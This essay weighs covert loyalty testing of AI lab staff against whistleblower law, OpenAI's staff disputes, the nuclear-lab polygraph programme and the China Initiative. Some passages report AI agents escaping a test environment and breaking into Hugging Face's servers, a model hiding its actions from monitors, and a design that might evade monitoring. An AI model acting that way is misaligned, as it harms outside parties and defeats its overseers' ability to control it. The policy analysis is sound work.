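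The public depends on such contacts because outsiders see little of what happens before a developer releases a model. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent the company on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the group.

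If this account is right, fear did not stop the two employees from warning their managers, who carried on anyway. Covert tests would not have caused that failure. But the lawmakers learned of the warnings from a newspaper, presumably because somebody who knew about them had talked to a journalist. Tests that use fake journalists would make such conversations rarer.

### OpenAI's agreements with departing staff

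In May 2024 Vox, an American news site, reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left without signing, although he estimated his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it to do so. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce these terms.

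A former employee who told a reporter about the agreement that April would have broken a confidentiality promise that the company had given up trying to enforce by the end of May. If the reporter had been a covert loyalty tester, the company would have recorded the disclosure as disloyal and kept the agreement.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also considered ordinary whistleblower laws inadequate, because these mostly cover illegal acts and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

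The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to let staff criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. Their anonymity suggests that some staff were afraid even after the company had withdrawn the exit terms, though four people is a small group.

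In a complaint to the US securities regulator, the SEC, that became public in July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower payments. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. SEC rules forbid impeding anyone from contacting the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company that tested its staff with a fake SEC official could violate the same rule by making them wary of real ones.

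Senators also wrote to OpenAI that summer. In a letter from Senator Schatz's office, they asked whether the company itself had the strict anti-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels that it required of its suppliers.

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 resembles the 2026 cases. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses his account of it. Aschenbrenner said that he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo, which said the company's security was too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. By his account, the leak was a document about safety preparations that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

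Aschenbrenner warned about the same theft that covert tests are meant to prevent. A company may have good grounds for dismissing such a person, but it loses an employee who takes espionage seriously, and others may become less willing to point out weak security.

### Hunting for leakers at X and Meta

Companies have secrets worth protecting, even from well-meaning employees. Source code, for example, can reveal security flaws that expose millions of users, and few people would consider publishing it whistleblowing. In March 2023 Twitter found that somebody had posted parts of its source code on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub removed the code at Twitter's request, and Twitter asked a federal court to make GitHub identify the person who had posted it and anyone who had downloaded it. Twitter could take these steps without deceiving any of its staff.

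In 2022, Elon Musk said that his car company, Tesla, had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. This method is called a canary trap, and a short email is enough for one. Nine gaps between sentences allow 2^9, or 512, versions, so a company could give each of 500 employees a unique copy.

In February 2025 Meta told The Verge that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and that it expected to dismiss more. Journalists had been publishing remarks that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made in staff meetings, and an internal warning about leaks had also leaked. Meta did not publish what each of the 20 had disclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether any of it concerned a danger to the public, though most of it may have been gossip or product plans.

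Neither company is known to have used fake journalists in these hunts. Canary traps and searches of access logs do less damage to whistleblowing than fake journalists would, because employees can still trust that someone who claims to be a reporter is one. But these methods identify whistleblowers as easily as people who leak gossip. A researcher who sends a journalist a company memo about a dangerous model may be sending a copy marked to identify its source. Paraphrasing the memo would be safer.

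AI developers can also argue that employees are poor judges of what is safe to disclose. A researcher who removes the obvious secrets from a document may leave in a detail from which a competitor could learn which methods work. A description of gaps in a company's monitoring could help an attacker. US law is meant to balance secrecy against the reporting of wrongdoing. Federal trade-secret law, for example, protects an employee who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection does not cover sending the secret to a newspaper.

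### California's law

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the main American law written for whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Its special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". The act defines that as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of several forms:

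- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation, and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly.

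The special protection may not apply to an engineer who speeds up training runs and notices that a model is hiding its actions from its monitors, because safety may not be part of the engineer's job. The protection would not cover a safety researcher either if the researcher's only concern was that a model might help fraudsters steal $200 million, unless the company had also broken the act. California's general whistleblower law may help either of them if they suspect that the company has broken another law. It also forbids employers from retaliating against an employee because they believe the employee has disclosed, or may disclose, such information to the government.

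That last provision matters if a tester poses as a regulator. An employee who gives the tester evidence of a crime has not told the government anything, but the company now knows the employee was willing to. Dismissing the employee for that willingness would probably be illegal in California. Federal law also makes it a crime to pose as a federal official to obtain documents or anything of value, so a company's lawyers should reject the idea.

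Fake journalists are a more realistic danger, because no comparable law generally stops a company from sending one. They would not directly undermine SB 53, since the act does not protect disclosures to the press. The people most at risk are those the act does not cover. The engineer who speeds up training may have no protected way to report concerns outside the company, and so may be the most likely to go to a reporter.

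### Federal and European proposals and channels

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover many more people. Senator Grassley, who challenged the FBI over its insider threat training, introduced the bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and House members introduced a matching one. It is not known to have become law by late 2026.

The bill would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They could report a breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, or a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. The last category would cover a memo like Aschenbrenner's. They could make these reports to federal regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or their own managers. They could take a claim of retaliation to the Labor Department, and to a federal court if the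 department did not decide in time.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously, and the office can ask them questions through a secure inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover such reports from 2 August 2026. A researcher in San Francisco can also use the channel, but might struggle to enforce the directive's protections against an American employer.

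Unlike SB 53, the directive protects people who go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. A loyalty test that uses a fake journalist would therefore interfere with a route that European law protects.

| Law or channel | Effect of a fake regulator | Effect of a fake journalist |
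|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff may refuse to talk to real state or federal investigators | None on the routes the act protects, but serious for staff it leaves out |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | The same, and staff may also distrust people who say they work for Congress | Much the same as under SB 53, though it leaves out fewer people |
| EU reporting channel | Small for reports made through the official website, larger if an official phones | Undermines public disclosure, which the directive sometimes protects |

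Even a whistleblower who starts at an official website usually has to answer questions later and decide whether the person asking them is genuine. The AI Office's inbox helps because its replies arrive through the same channel as the original report. American regulators could copy this cheaply.

### What the developers promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can report concerns to internal contacts or an anonymous hotline, and the policy allows them to go to government agencies. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy published the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would stop people from raising safety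 concerns publicly. Google and Meta forbid retaliation in general codes of conduct, which also cover matters such as bribery and harassment.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has legally required the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. A loyalty test that uses a fake regulator or journalist would not break the wording of a promise about an internal hotline, but it could make staff doubt that the hotline is anonymous.

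Anthropic has promised staff that they may raise safety concerns in public, and talking to a reporter is an obvious way to do so. A loyalty test that uses a fake journalist could therefore undermine this promise more easily than it could undermine one about a hotline. An employer could not sensibly allow public criticism and also treat every conversation with a reporter as a failed test. It could still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets in those conversations, which is a narrower rule and easier to defend.

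### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

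OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Journal reported that some of the material had allegedly gone to an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI did not name the organisation or describe the material, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). On 9 October the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

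The day before, the researchers had published an open letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual cases are quite different:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as it went along.
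- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that senior people knew about this, that he consulted his managers and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

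Wang reported her own mistake promptly, as a security team would want staff to do. If her account is complete, her case involved neither a warning nor a leak. Colleagues who believe her may be slower to report their own mistakes.

According to Constantin, the House Democrats' letter added that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones during the investigation and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Signal is an encrypted messaging service that can delete messages automatically after a set time. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

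An investigator could reasonably see disappearing messages as an attempt to hide something, but they are also a sensible precaution for anyone whose phone a foreign state might steal. They are stronger evidence of leaking when fewer innocent colleagues use them. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a researcher has leaked secrets, and that 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages. If 60% of other safety researchers also use them, finding them should raise the investigator's estimate only to about 14%. If only 10% of the others do, it should rise to 50%. Nobody has published the share of OpenAI's safety researchers who use them.

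### A breach or a warning

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI used a covert test, but the dispute illustrates a problem that any loyalty test would face at such a company. If a researcher working on an accident privately told an outside auditor that the records the company had supplied were incomplete, a security officer would see confidential information leaving through an unapproved channel, while the auditor would see a warning that prevented a misleading report. Both descriptions would be accurate, and the researcher's motive would not settle which should count for more, because people can break a sensible rule for good reasons.

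Korbak and colleagues say that norms changed without notice, while OpenAI says that its policies were clear. Tech Times UK notes that OpenAI had worked with both METR and Redwood Research on the outside assessment of the breach, so the question is probably what the researchers were allowed to tell these organisations and how, rather than whether they could talk to them at all. Publishing the relevant rules, with the secrets removed, would let others judge which account is closer to the truth, but there may be no written rules for a new kind of investigation.

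The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers mostly describe doing their jobs. SB 53 may not help them much if the dispute is about what they told outsiders. The act's special protection does not cover disclosures to METR or Redwood Research, even about a catastrophic danger, because neither is a government authority. Balesni's discussions with executives might be protected if they concerned such a danger, but the company says it dismissed nobody for raising concerns.

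There is also a case for OpenAI's strictness. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. The technique was both a trade secret and a safety concern. The three researchers deny being the source of the leak, which they say undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. OpenAI may also have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more secrets or harming its position in a lawsuit, so its silence about the details does not prove that it has none.

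Much about the dismissals remains unknown. The House Democrats asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. It would also help to know how the company treats staff who are equally careless with commercial partners. If it usually warns them, the dismissals would look more like a response to contact with safety organisations, but if it dismisses them too, OpenAI's explanation would be easier to believe.

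The evidence that the dismissals frightened other staff comes mainly from the three who were dismissed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and Wang said that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they also know the people concerned. On 11 September, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say it. Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked the researchers' public remarks to their dismissal. Some colleagues may see a link anyway, and whether they speak will depend on what they believe, as it does with covert tests.

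A fake safety evaluator would be especially harmful in this setting. Staff who had seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with real evaluators would have good reason to say as little as possible to a new one, and an evaluator who hears only approved answers may miss the next monitoring failure. On 12 September, Altman had publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. An outsider would find it harder to impersonate an evaluator who has a desk and a company badge than one who only phones. But the security team could issue a badge to a tester, so OpenAI would also need to promise never to do this.

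Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help the security team, which otherwise cannot easily tell whether an employee ignored a limit or had to guess where it was. Without them, a covert test would only produce more of these unclear cases.

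## Whether suspicion drives researchers away

A researcher who no longer trusts the security team can resign instead of keeping quiet, and at an AI developer, a rival nearby usually has a job to offer. No known study has counted resignations after a covert loyalty test. The closest precedent comes from the US nuclear weapons laboratories, where in 1999 the government began using polygraphs to screen scientists it already trusted with secrets. These scientists knew about the tests and nobody posed as a spy, but like the targets of a covert test, they had to prove their loyalty without being suspected of anything.

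### Polygraphs at the weapons laboratories

The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, introduced the polygraph programme during the alarm over Wen Ho Lee. It planned to test about 3,000 employees but cut the number to about 800 after laboratory staff protested, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). In late 2000 Congress passed a law extending the tests to as many as 5,000 more employees, AIP's *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories* (2000) reports. The energy secretary could grant temporary waivers, but not to protect a laboratory's scientific vitality. President Clinton signed the law, which also authorised defence spending, but said the polygraph requirements would harm national security. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2003, a senator said up to 20,000 people were subject to the tests.

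Sandia's Senior Scientists and Engineers warned in *Polygraphs and Security* (1999) that polygraph tests could drive away talented staff and put off applicants. They expected the tests to cast suspicion on many loyal people, whose careers might suffer even if investigators later cleared them. They also thought laboratory staff would have little faith in the polygraph, since most had graduate degrees in the physical sciences. AI researchers would probably be just as skeptical of a covert test's statistics.

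This was a prediction, but by September 2000 Alan Zelicoff, a senior scientist at Sandia who had worked on a review of polygraphs, was already reporting "a palpable sense of decline in morale", according to Government Executive's *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests* (2000). Zelicoff opposed the programme as well as witnessing its effects.

In June 2000, two missing hard drives containing nuclear weapons data turned up behind a photocopier at Los Alamos. The energy secretary asked Howard Baker, a former senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, to find out what had gone wrong. After hearing complaints there that summer, Baker and Hamilton (2000) concluded in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* that morale and productivity at the laboratory were devastated and that its ability to attract and keep talented people had "already been eroded".

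They did not quantify this. One employee told them that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half the laboratory's computing scientists in three years, but they offered no staff records to support this. Those three years also began before the polygraph programme, and computing specialists could earn far more elsewhere during the technology boom of the late 1990s.

Baker and Hamilton blamed the combined effects of the Lee case, a recent forest fire and the investigation into the hard drives. FBI agents had put crime-scene tape across offices, and some employees had taken second mortgages to pay their lawyers. The scientists also strongly opposed polygraphs, but Baker and Hamilton said that judging whether the tests were speeding up departures was beyond the scope of their review.

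They also heard how a laboratory can lose the help of employees who stay. One employee said that a year earlier they would have tried to work with the security staff, but were now too frightened to talk to anybody. Another said that a government office had encouraged staff to report more security violations and had then targeted those who did. If an AI developer punished staff for how they handled a fake recruiter, it could likewise expect them to report fewer real ones.

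In October 2000 the energy secretary set up the Commission on Science and Security, under John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary. It reported in 2002 that co-operation between scientists and security staff had been "badly damaged". It advised the department to use polygraphs mainly in investigations and only sparingly for screening. Hamre wrote in *Science and Security at Risk*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the security measures had contributed to a decline in morale, which was worst at the weapons laboratories.

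Hamre thought that trusting scientists was compatible with checking them, and he wanted the checks to be transparent, unobtrusive and selective. A covert loyalty test can be selective, and it is unobtrusive until somebody discovers it, but it cannot be transparent in the way he meant.

The National Research Council also warned in 2003 that innocent people might resign or never apply for fear of a false result. The four assessments have similar conclusions but are based on different kinds of evidence.

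| Assessment | Loss described | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia’s Senior Scientists and Engineers, 1999 | Departures and fewer applicants | Prediction |
| Baker and Hamilton, 2000 | Low morale, weaker recruitment and retention | Interviews and visits, with several causes mixed together |
| Commission on Science and Security, 2002 | Damaged co-operation and trust | The commission's own inquiries |
| National Research Council, 2003 | Lower morale and productivity, lost staff and applicants | Prediction from the polygraph's error rate |

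There is good evidence that scientists were unhappy, since observers with no stake in the dispute heard this from many people. The evidence that polygraphs made them leave is much weaker, because none of these findings comes from comparing resignations or applications before and after testing began.

In April 2003 the Department of Energy proposed keeping its polygraph programme as it was, and it replaced that proposal only in January 2005, in its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005). The final rule took effect in October 2006 and ended general polygraph screening of job applicants. The department cited the practice of the intelligence agencies and the National Research Council's report, according to FCW's *DOE partially yields on mandatory polygraphs for employees* (2006). It refused to abolish the tests, and people in certain high-risk jobs still faced an evaluation every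 five years (Secrecy News, 2006). The change shows that the scientific case for the programme had failed, but it does not show that the programme had driven large numbers of researchers away.

Even a reliable count of departures from Los Alamos would be an uncertain guide to how many researchers would leave AI developers. Many weapons scientists who resented the polygraph probably stayed because they had few alternatives. But a failed polygraph could threaten a scientist's whole career in classified research, whereas an AI researcher who failed a company's private test might find another job before anyone outside the company heard about it.

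### The China Initiative

Better figures exist on scientists who feared investigation by the US government. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which it said would stop economic espionage. But the department mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions in grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the department had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists under the initiative and prosecuted two dozen. After Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

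Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of these said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Loyal employees facing a covert test would also have most reason to fear making an honest mistake.

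The percentages are probably too high. The organisers sent the survey through professional associations, so people who felt affected by the initiative were more likely to answer, and respondents knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that both problems would exaggerate the harm. Many respondents also feared anti-Asian violence, which had become more common during the pandemic. But people who were more afraid were more likely to consider leaving, even after the researchers allowed for seniority, field and region. Junior staff were more likely to consider leaving than senior staff.

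To see who actually left, the team searched a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who had published their first paper while at a US institution. It counted an author as having moved once they began publishing from China and stopped giving a US address. The growth rates below are calculated from these counts.

| Field | Moves to China, 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | Growth a year, 2010–18 | Growth a year, 2018–21 |
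|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 12% | 15% |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 14% | 15% |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 15% | 7% |
| Social sciences and others | 13 | 57 | 75 | 20% | 10% |
| All fields | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 14% | 12% |

Departures were already rising quickly before 2018. Afterwards they rose by more people each year, but the percentage growth rate fell slightly overall and rose only in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences.

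The team's 2023 version in *PNAS* included moves to every country and suggests a much sharper change. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and by 75% after the initiative began. If the 75% covers 2018 to 2021, annual growth rose from about 7% to about 21%. The initiative may well have driven people away, but the estimate of how many depends heavily on whom the team counts.

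China was also becoming a more attractive place to work, with generous research budgets, prestige and capable colleagues. According to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), the number of scientists returning to China from all countries rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Much of that growth came before the China Initiative began.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere, a loss of about 2.3% a year. The group is small, and there is no comparable figure for researchers of other origins, but the result suggests that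 far more people think about leaving than actually leave.

A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, now one of China's leading developers. Sheehan and Zhuang also saw signs that more Chinese researchers were choosing never to come to the United States. An AI developer could similarly lose applicants who heard about covert tests and went elsewhere, and they would be even harder to count than resignations.

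Researchers who stay may also produce less. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, into scientists' foreign ties. Scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their work had less impact. In interviews, several said they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Part of this harm came from suspended grants, which have no close equivalent in a company's loyalty tests.

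The China Initiative was a much greater shock than a test given to everyone would be. A scientist under investigation faced prison, while an employee who fails a company's test usually faces dismissal at worst. The initiative also fell mainly on one ethnic group, whose members could reasonably conclude that the government suspected them because of their origins. If a company chose people to test at random, including its executives, nobody could say that it had singled out their group.

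But to escape the China Initiative, researchers had to leave the United States or give up federal money, and perhaps move a family across the world. Researchers at an AI developer only need to change jobs to escape its security team, so milder suspicion could cause more resignations there than the China Initiative caused departures from the country.

### How easily AI researchers can leave

California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave one AI developer and start at another almost immediately, as long as they don't take the first company's trade secrets. Moving can take longer in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff there to non-compete periods of up to a year.

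Rivals will also pay a great deal to recruit researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a competitor look desperate, and probably few people received such offers. But Meta did hire several OpenAI researchers that summer. Wired reported in August that two recent recruits to Meta's new laboratory had already returned to OpenAI, which suggests that researchers in such demand can readily leave an employer if they dislike how they are treated.

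The most widely quoted retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through its own database. In 2025 it estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. These figures are not audited staff records, and they are old for such a fast-growing industry. If they are roughly right, Anthropic was losing about 11% of its staff a year and OpenAI about 18%, so resignations were common even without fake recruiters.

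The figures do not show why people left. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable models, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. This is a clear case of a researcher leaving for a rival because he had lost trust in his employer. Most departures are harder to interpret, because someone who is angry with an employer may also have a better offer, and someone who leaves for money may claim to have left on principle.

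If staff discovered a covert testing programme, the most sought-after researchers would probably be among the first to leave, because they have the best offers. Some safety researchers might also leave on principle. Employees whose shares would lose value if they left might stay but become less helpful. An insider paid by a foreign state would have strong reason to stay. If a laboratory had 499 loyal employees and one disloyal one, and 50 of the loyal employees left without being replaced, the share of disloyal people with access would rise slightly, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 450.

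Covert tests are also harder to design because many loyal researchers would listen to an ordinary job offer. According to AsiaOne, Abdulrahman Alfozan's contact in the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him from OpenAI for a new AI venture. A security team that copied this approach would have to start with a job offer. The company would then learn who was thinking of leaving, and staff might reasonably suspect that this was the test's real purpose.

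### Foreign staff and the vetting debate

Foreign researchers might have particular reason to resent such tests. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad, according to an estimate that Just Security cites from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. A fake recruiter approaching a researcher from China would probably claim a Chinese connection to be believable. Even a programme that chose people at random could look like ethnic suspicion to those tested if it tailored its scripts to their nationality.

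Foreign researchers' position was already uncertain in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. A foreign researcher might have concluded that the government could stop their work overnight with a letter, whatever their own conduct.

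A Just Security article argues for vetting based on employees' access and behaviour, not nationality alone. Most staff would need only basic checks. People who test for biological or chemical weapons risks would answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw model weights would face the closest scrutiny. The article warns that treating every foreign national as a presumptive risk would push talent abroad. The experience of the China Initiative makes this plausible, but it is still a prediction for AI companies.

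Graded vetting is also easier to accept because people know about it. When an employer hires an outside agency to investigate someone's character for a job, California law requires the employer to disclose the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. These rules allow an applicant who dislikes the scrutiny to turn down the job, which is less disruptive for everyone than a resignation three years later. Applicants cannot weigh up a covert testing programme because they don't know about it. Critics say the disclosure rules hinder counterintelligence checks, because the company may not want a suspect to see what it has found.

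Retention figures may miss some of the harm to employees on work visas. A foreign employee whose right to stay depends on a job may not dare to resign without another offer, and may instead avoid sensitive projects or stop speaking to strangers at conferences.

### Staff who want stricter security

Some researchers might prefer an employer that took more precautions. Reuters reported in November 2026 (via AsiaOne) that OpenAI employees had been warning of weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some employees came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

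The employees worried that foreign governments could obtain OpenAI's technology fairly easily. The company kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it stored much of its most sensitive work separately and that the shared code did not include model weights. In August 2026 it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improving security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

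Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition was so intense. DePue had resigned in April 2026, but Reuters did not say that security was the reason. The article therefore shows that some staff wanted better protection, but not that they left because they lacked it. A company that ignored them might still lose people like Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was dismissed after warning about espionage.

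A defender of covert tests could say that such employees would welcome a security team that took spies seriously. Some probably would, particularly if they had watched a company leave its secrets unprotected for years. A developer that told applicants about its tests might even attract people who wanted strict security and put off those who did not.

However, the OpenAI employees asked for limits on access to information, and Reuters did not report that they asked to be tested by people posing as spies. People can want secrecy and still object to a method of enforcing it, as some did at the weapons laboratories. The Commission on Science and Security met no scientist who thought protecting national security information was unimportant. One Los Alamos employee told Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory had objected to every recent relaxation of security, and that the government had accepted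 none of its recommendations. But colleagues there strongly opposed the polygraph.

This difference makes sense. A lock on the code protects a loyal researcher from suspicion after a leak, because the records show who could have opened it, whereas a staged bribe puts that researcher under suspicion before anything has leaked. Research also found that students in seasonal jobs were less inclined to return if their employer had monitored them without notice, though they were not asked how much they valued security.

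A developer could test whether its own staff were different by asking them, in an anonymous survey, to choose between two equally well-protected employers, only one of which used fake recruiters to test its staff covertly. It could also ask how much extra pay they would want to work for that employer. The answers would show only intentions, which shouldn't be taken literally, as with the 61% of scientists who thought about leaving the United States. But managers would still learn something useful before deceiving anyone if even the employees who complained about weak security chose the company without fake recruiters.

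### How many resignations would cancel the gain

Whether losing researchers matters more than preventing thefts depends on how many leave and how much each theft would cost. Suppose that:

- 500 employees can reach the model weights or the most valuable research.
- Without covert tests, there is a 2% chance each year that one of them enables a serious theft.
- The tests cut that chance by a quarter, to 1.5%.
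- A theft would cost the company $10 billion.
- The programme costs $5 million a year to run.
- Each extra resignation costs $5 million in recruitment, delayed work and knowledge that helps a rival.

All these numbers are invented. The tests prevent an average of $50 million in losses a year (0.5% of $10 billion), or $45 million after the cost of running them. Nine extra resignations a year would cancel that gain. In general, if p is the yearly chance of a theft, r the share of thefts that the tests prevent, L the cost of a theft, K the cost of the programme and C the cost of a resignation, the break-even number is:

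N = (p × r × L − K) / C

Nine people are 1.8% of the 500. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Extra resignations a year that cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| A theft costs $1 billion | 0 |
| A theft costs $100 billion | 99 |
| The chance of theft without tests is 0.5% | 1 or 2 |
| The tests prevent 16% of thefts | About 5 |
| Each resignation costs $20 million | About 2 |
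| New recruits are ten times as likely to steal as the people they replace | About 5 |

The 16% is the chance of catching a lone seller by testing 100 of 500 employees at random, so that row describes a programme that deters nobody. The last row includes the risk that a foreign state places someone among the replacements. In the original example, each employee has a 1 in 25,000 chance of enabling a theft in a given year. A recruit ten times as risky would add about $3.6 million a year in expected losses, on top of the $5 million the resignation costs.

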